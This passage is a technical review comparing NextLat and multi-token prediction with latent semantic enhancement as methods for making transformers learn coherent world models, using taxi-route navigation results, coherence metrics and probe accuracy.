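Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, hₜ is a "belief state", which means that it contains everything in the history that helps to predict the rest of the sequence. The proof works backwards from the end. Before the last move, the state only has to give the right probabilities for that move, and exact next-move prediction guarantees this. Now suppose that the state after k + 1 moves is a belief state. The state after k moves gives the probability of each next move, and g gives the state that each move leads to, so

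P(xₖ₊₁, …, x_T | hₖ) = P(xₖ₊₁ | hₖ) · P(xₖ₊₂, …, x_T | hₖ₊₁)

Both factors on the right are correct, so the state after k moves is also a belief state. Repeating this step extends the result to the whole sequence.

The theorem doesn't show that the state is compact. A state that stored every move would satisfy both conditions, because adding a move to a list is an easy update, but it would differ for every route to the same intersection. Only practical limits, such as the size of hₜ and the simplicity of g, could push the model to represent those routes with the same state. The theorem also assumes exact next-move prediction, which on random-walk data would already make the model's behaviour coherent. It therefore gives a reason to try the method but does not predict how much an imperfect network will gain.

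### Results on random-walk routes

Teoh and colleagues trained four versions of the same transformer on the random-walk taxi data. One is the plain version, one is NextLat, one predicts each of the next several moves separately, and one predicts each later move given the real moves before it. The effective rank in the table estimates how many dimensions the final activations use.

| Training objective | Valid routes (%) | Compression score | Effective rank | Valid with 75% random detours (%) |
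|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move only | 97.0 | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0 |
| Several moves, separately | 98.1 | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| Several moves, in sequence | 97.1 | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87.0 |
| NextLat | 98.7 | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0 |

NextLat has the best compression score, but its lead over the plain version is only 0.06. According to the paper, NextLat consistently outperforms every other version on all the measures, but on detours it ties with the version that predicts several moves separately. The table has no standard errors. If they are similar to those in the original study (0.02 for a compression score near 0.5, and 0.04 to 0.05 for the hardest detours), NextLat's gains over the plain version in compression and on detours are each about twice the standard error of the difference, so the gains are probably real but their size is uncertain.

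In the other two versions, the measures did not change together. Predicting several moves separately cut the effective rank by almost two-thirds and improved performance on detours as much as NextLat did, but did not change the compression score. Predicting them in sequence halved the compression score without worsening performance on routes or detours. A network can therefore become more robust without becoming more consistent in the continuations it accepts, and the reverse may also be possible.

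Teoh and colleagues also redrew each model's street map with Vafa and colleagues' algorithm. NextLat's map has visibly fewer false streets, and most of them are short. This fits the drop in the share of invalid routes from 3.0% to 1.3%. It does not show that NextLat learned the streets better, because the model may instead have become better at tracking the taxi's position. Beckmann and colleagues traced a plain random-walk model's illegal turns to losing that position.

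### How much the set-up explains

NextLat had a compression score of 0.71, and the plain version, trained without the new objective, scored 0.65. Vafa and colleagues reported 0.50 for random walks, so at least 0.15 of the 0.21 difference between their score and NextLat's does not come from the new objective.

Teoh and colleagues kept the original model's 48 layers but cut the activations from 1,600 numbers to 384, which left 88 million parameters. In their tests, adding depth helped substantially, while adding width made almost no difference. To make six passes through the data practical, they used sequence packing, which joins several rides into one long input and prevents the network from using information from one ride when processing another. Most versions finished training in under three days on a single GPU.

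They also made the evaluation easier by limiting destinations to those within 50 moves, half the original limit. They argue that random walks do not teach a model to plan long trips, so failures on such trips are weak evidence about its map. That is reasonable, but excluding distant destinations also removes many of the tracking failures that the compression test would otherwise detect.

The shorter trips probably explain most of the rise from 0.50 to 0.65. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the compression test themselves, this smaller plain model did no better than the original large one. If the extra passes or the narrower layers had made the model much more coherent by this measure, the smaller model should have scored higher in their test too.

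On detours, however, the plain version scored 85%, compared with 74% for the original model, which was tested on ordinary held-out trips, typically much shorter than 50 moves. Easier trips are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, and longer training may have helped. The new objective adds another 10 points, about as much as all the other changes together.

Comparing NextLat with the plain version on the same trips avoids these problems, but it doesn't show whether the 0.06 gain would grow or disappear on trips longer than 50 moves, where plain models fail most often.

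### Predicting several moves at once

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) starts from multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict the next K tokens at every position. Each token after the first has an extra layer that predicts it from the current activations, and the researchers discard these layers after training.

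Their theory covers a simplified case in which training changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. In that case, next-token training mainly draws together the activations of histories that share the same next token. Multi-token training also does this for histories that share a token several steps later, which should help the network treat different routes to the same state alike.

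Two-step training can also merge states that should stay separate. Zhong and colleagues trained a small linear model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. With one-step training, the model learned only the links in those paths. With two-step training, it also strengthened a link from A to D, because D leads to E just as C does. They call such invented links structural hallucinations.

The risk seems especially high for taxi routes, where the tokens are compass directions. Two taxis on opposite sides of Manhattan may both turn north three moves from now. Under the theory, their histories are equivalent at that step, even though the taxis are at different intersections and have different destinations.

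To reduce the problem, Zhong and colleagues add what they call latent semantic enhancement. Let ĥₙ,ₖ be the output of the extra layer that predicts the token k steps ahead. The added loss is

0.1 Σ ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − hₙ₊ₖ₋₁‖² + 0.1 Σ ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − E(xₙ₊ₖ)‖²

The first term pulls the prediction towards the actual activations just before that token, after the network has read the true tokens in between. The second pulls the prediction towards E(xₙ₊ₖ), the network's input vector for that token.

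Unlike g in NextLat, the extra layers don't receive the moves in between. When several futures are possible, the prediction that minimises squared error is an average of the states they lead to, which may not match any real state. This matters less on shortest paths than it would on random walks, because the origin and destination of a shortest path almost determine the route.

On an artificial street network with 100 intersections, a model trained to predict the next token assigned 0.2% of its probability to illegal moves. Training to predict four tokens raised this to 1.1%, and the correction lowered it only to 0.6%.

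### Results on shortest-path routes

For Manhattan, Zhong and colleagues trained 12-layer networks for 30 passes over the shortest-path data. In the table, "enhanced" means multi-token prediction with the added loss.

| Training objective | Intersection probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move only | 0.926 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
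| 4 moves | 0.964 | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 0.708 |
| 8 moves | 0.964 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| 4 moves, enhanced | 0.943 | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 0.727 |
| 8 moves, enhanced | 0.967 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

The plain network's scores are almost identical to the original shortest-path model's, so too little training is unlikely to have caused the original model's incoherence.

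The enhanced eight-move network raised compression precision from 0.108 to 0.143, about two standard errors, but still failed the test for six out of seven states. Its distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, about 3.5 standard errors, so the clearest change was a loss of coherence. Zhong and colleagues describe the enhanced networks as balancing the two demands better than ordinary multi-token prediction. That holds for the four-move version, but the enhanced eight-move network has the lowest distinction precision of all five networks.

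They also report that the activations after two routes to the same state became more alike, with the average cosine similarity rising from 0.69 to 0.85. They give no figure for different states in Manhattan, so this could mean that all the activations became more alike. That happened on one of their artificial street networks when they dropped the second term of the added loss, which raised the similarity of unrelated states from 0.09 to 0.68.

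The detour test replaces only 1% of moves, which leaves about 68% of trips undisturbed if they are as long as those in the original data. The enhanced eight-move network's success rate on the other 32% is then roughly

(0.733 − 0.68 × 0.998) / 0.32 ≈ 0.17

where 0.998 is its success rate without detours. The same calculation gives about 0.05 for the plain network. This may be a real improvement, but the best network still fails on most trips that contain even one detour. Zhong and colleagues do not report results with 10% detours, which the original shortest-path model rarely survived.

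These results cannot show which method is better. NextLat's detour figure comes from a model trained on random walks, and such models handle detours far better even without NextLat. The networks also differ in depth, and their compression scores start from very different levels. NextLat removed about 17% of the plain version's compression failures, and the enhanced eight-move network removed about 4%. Training the same network with each method, on the same trips from both sets of routes, would give a fair comparison. Both gains are much smaller than the difference that random-walk training made in the original study.

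### Coherence scores and probe scores

The five shortest-path networks show little sign that training that raises probe accuracy also raises coherence, as it should if a probe measures how good a model's map is. Predicting four moves instead of one raised probe accuracy from 92.6% to 96.4%, but compression hardly changed and distinction precision fell. Adding the enhancement to the four-move network then lowered probe accuracy to 94.3%, while compression and distinction precision both rose, though by no more than chance could explain. Across all five networks, distinction precision was always lower where probe accuracy was higher.

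One reason may be that the probe reads the last layer. A network that predicts only the next turn can discard the taxi's position by that layer, once it has computed the turn. One that must also predict later turns has to keep the position available there, which makes it easier to decode but doesn't necessarily improve the choice of turns. Similarly, the chess networks that learned to report the board had much better probe scores but did not make legal moves more often.

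Teoh and colleagues do not report an intersection probe for their Manhattan models. Probe accuracy would have had little room to improve, since Beckmann and colleagues could already decode nearly every intersection from the plain version. The gains from NextLat show that coherence can rise even when position can already be decoded almost perfectly.

### Beyond taxi routes

Teoh and colleagues also tested NextLat on a task where the state is the order of five objects after a series of shuffles. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 shuffles and tested them on 36. Both the plain and the NextLat transformer failed, as did a plain one trained on 36 shuffles. But the small network g, which they normally discard, was more than 95% accurate when it updated the state by itself. Through the added objective, g had learned a rule that worked at new lengths, while the transformer was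 still limited by its few layers. Running g alone on long taxi rides would show whether it can also track the taxi when the transformer can't.

On an arithmetic puzzle where the model must combine four given numbers to make a target number, NextLat raised accuracy from 33.1% to 58.7%. Ordinary multi-token prediction reached 57.3%, so most of that gain does not depend on predicting internal states.

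The largest test used language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice benchmarks was 58.82% for the plain model, 58.79% for NextLat with one-step prediction and 59.21% with two-step prediction. Both NextLat models were slightly worse than the plain model at predicting the next token. Teoh and colleagues call the improvement modest and inconsistent across tasks, and suggest that larger models might benefit more.

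The network g learned to predict the language model's states several tokens ahead. Teoh and colleagues used it to draft text for the transformer to check, and on Wikipedia the transformer accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens at a time. This makes generation faster, but neither this result nor the benchmarks show that the model treats equivalent histories alike. Zhong and colleagues tested only navigation and say they have not fully explored open-ended language. A direct test would give the plain and NextLat language models pairs of passages that describe the same situation in different words, then compare the continuations that each model accepts.
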